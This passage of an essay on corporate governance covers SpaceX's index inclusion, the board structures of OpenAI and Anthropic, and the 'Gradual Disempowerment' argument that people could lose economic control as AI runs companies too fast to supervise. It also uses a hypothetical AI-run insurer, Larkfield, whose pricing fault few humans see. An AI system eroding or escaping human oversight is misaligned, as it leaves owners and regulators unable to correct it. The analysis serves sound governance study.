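California's public pension fund CalPERS and two New York officials objected to these kinds of terms before SpaceX published its filing. Fortune reports that the filing included every provision they had criticized. The only sanction they had left was to refuse to buy the shares.

Index funds can't easily refuse to buy a company's shares, because index providers have begun to admit very large companies soon after they list. *How SpaceX benefits as Nasdaq eases its index inclusion rules* (Mint, 2026) and *SpaceX is joining the Nasdaq 100. Here's what to know* (Towfighi, 2026) describe Nasdaq's rules.

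| Index provider | Wait after a very large listing |
|---|---|
| Nasdaq (Nasdaq 100) | 15 days, previously at least three months |
| FTSE Russell | Five trading days |
| MSCI | Generally ten trading days |
| S&P (S&P 500) | At least 12 months, and the company must be profitable |

Nasdaq used to require that at least 10% of a company's shares be available to the public. SpaceX joined the Nasdaq 100 on 7 July with less than 5% available. Towfighi reports that investment products with $800 billion in assets track that index. A saver with $10,000 in one of them has about $100 in SpaceX. S&P 500 funds don't hold SpaceX yet.

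J.P. Morgan estimated that entry into the index would lead index funds to buy $4.3 billion of shares, about 0.2% of a company worth more than $2 trillion. The index counts only shares available for trading, so the funds will have to buy more as insiders become free to sell, but Musk can still outvote them all.

There is a good argument for adding newly listed companies to indexes quickly. Chief Investment Officer's *Closing the Representation Gap* points out that companies now stay private for longer and are huge when they list, so an index without them misrepresents the market. But investors who dislike a company's governance normally offer less for its shares, and a fund that has to buy at any price weakens that penalty. Index providers have some power over this, as S&P's refusal to change its rules shows. From 2017 to 2023, S&P also kept newly listed companies with several share classes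 out of the S&P 500.

OpenAI and Anthropic are structured differently. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of its directors. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the business and held about 26% of it after a reorganisation in October 2025. Ordinary shareholders would have trouble replacing either board, but someone other than the founder could. It is untested whether a trust or foundation would notice a fault sooner than shareholders.

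### The argument that owners will lose control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy without any AI system seizing power. People now influence companies explicitly, through votes, boycotts and strikes, and implicitly, because companies need human workers and customers. If AI does the work, the implicit influence fades. Competition then pushes companies to hand over more decisions to AI, because those that insist on close human oversight fall behind. The paper also argues that AI may work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to supervise it.

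In a milder version of this future, people still own capital and may grow richer, but they make fewer and fewer of the economic decisions. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has made a similar argument about owners, comparing them with landed aristocrats, who kept their estates for a while but lost power to the people who ran the new industries.

Larkfield shows how much the implicit check can matter. At an insurer run by people, pricing staff, claims handlers and accountants would have handled the faulty prices, and any of them might have objected, resigned or called a regulator. Few people at Larkfield see enough to do so.

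The record on shareholder voting supports some of the argument's premises better than others.

| Premise | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Owners keep formal powers that they seldom use | Strong support: management loses fewer than one in a hundred pay votes |
| The owners' side also delegates to AI | Some support: JPMorgan prepares votes with it, but people still decide |
| Competition forces companies to give up human oversight | None either way; this is a forecast |
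| AI will pursue bad incentives more effectively than people do | Indirect at most: companies changed pay plans to fit proxy advisors' rules before AI |
| The loss of influence cannot be reversed | None; Korean Air's chairman lost his board seat in 2019 after decades of family control |

The best-supported premise is that shareholders rarely defeated management, even long before AI. Many companies did well anyway, so if votes had little effect, something else kept managers in line, and part of it was probably the people inside the company. Kulveit and colleagues expect that check to disappear. Voting records can't show how much it mattered, so they leave the main question open.

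Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, expects that owners may also hand big-picture monitoring to machines. He notes that no company today has eliminated managers' discretion, because some changes are impossible to foresee. Full delegation would therefore go well beyond present practice.

### Why owners might do better

Cheaper research could give index funds a financial reason to be less passive. With the same figures as before (a one-in-ten chance of finding a problem, a 1% gain from fixing it and a 0.04% fee), Iliev and Lowry's model gives these break-even holdings.

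| Cost of researching one vote | Smallest holding that justifies it: direct owner | Smallest holding that justifies it: index manager |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $4 million | $10 billion |
| $20 | $20,000 | $50 million |

At $20 a vote, an index manager has reason to research most large companies. The table assumes that the AI is as good as an analyst and that the holder's vote changes the result, but the vote of someone with $20,000 invested almost never does. Medium-sized pension funds might gain the most, and AI representatives could combine the views of smaller savers. So far, the evidence shows only that some managers use AI to read filings, not that it has helped them catch a fault that people had missed.

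An AI-run firm might also keep better records, since software can log every price it sets, while human managers settle a lot in conversation. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI, in which every action would need a secure digital certificate to have legal effect. Anyone harmed by an action could trace it to the company and its human owners. The proposal would require new law, and its main purpose is to make someone answerable for harm.

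Larkfield's logs would help an investigator work out what had gone wrong, but shareholders would have trouble getting them beforehand. Since 2025, Delaware has limited most shareholder inspections to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, which Larkfield's AI drafts.

A founder with a majority of the votes is a stronger check than any stewardship team. If Larkfield had one, that person could replace the board and the AI system within days without persuading anyone. But the founder's majority would make other shareholders' oversight nominal, and the founder might miss the fault, misjudge it or prefer to hide it.

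Shareholders could also set limits before anything goes wrong. Fagan describes companies whose charters contain detailed instructions for their automated operations. Larkfield's charter could require an outside actuary to approve any large fall in prices, so nobody would have to win a vote during a dispute. Such limits would work only for faults that someone had thought of. In most US companies, the board also has to propose a charter change before shareholders can approve it.

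Lenders can act without a majority by refusing a new loan or charging more for it, and AI companies are borrowing heavily. UAO Research cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI-linked companies are heading towards making up about 14% of the main US index of relatively safe corporate bonds. However, lenders care mainly about repayment, so they may tolerate a fault that costs shareholders billions.

Courts can award damages and order changes, but usually after the harm has occurred, and terms like SpaceX's keep some cases out of court. Regulators have more power in some industries than in others. US states require insurers to obtain an actuary's opinion on their estimates every year, although the actuary may be the insurer's own employee. If the regulator doubted Larkfield's figures, it could demand the data on unsettled claims and restrict new sales without asking shareholders, but it would need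 staff who understood the estimates well enough to question them.
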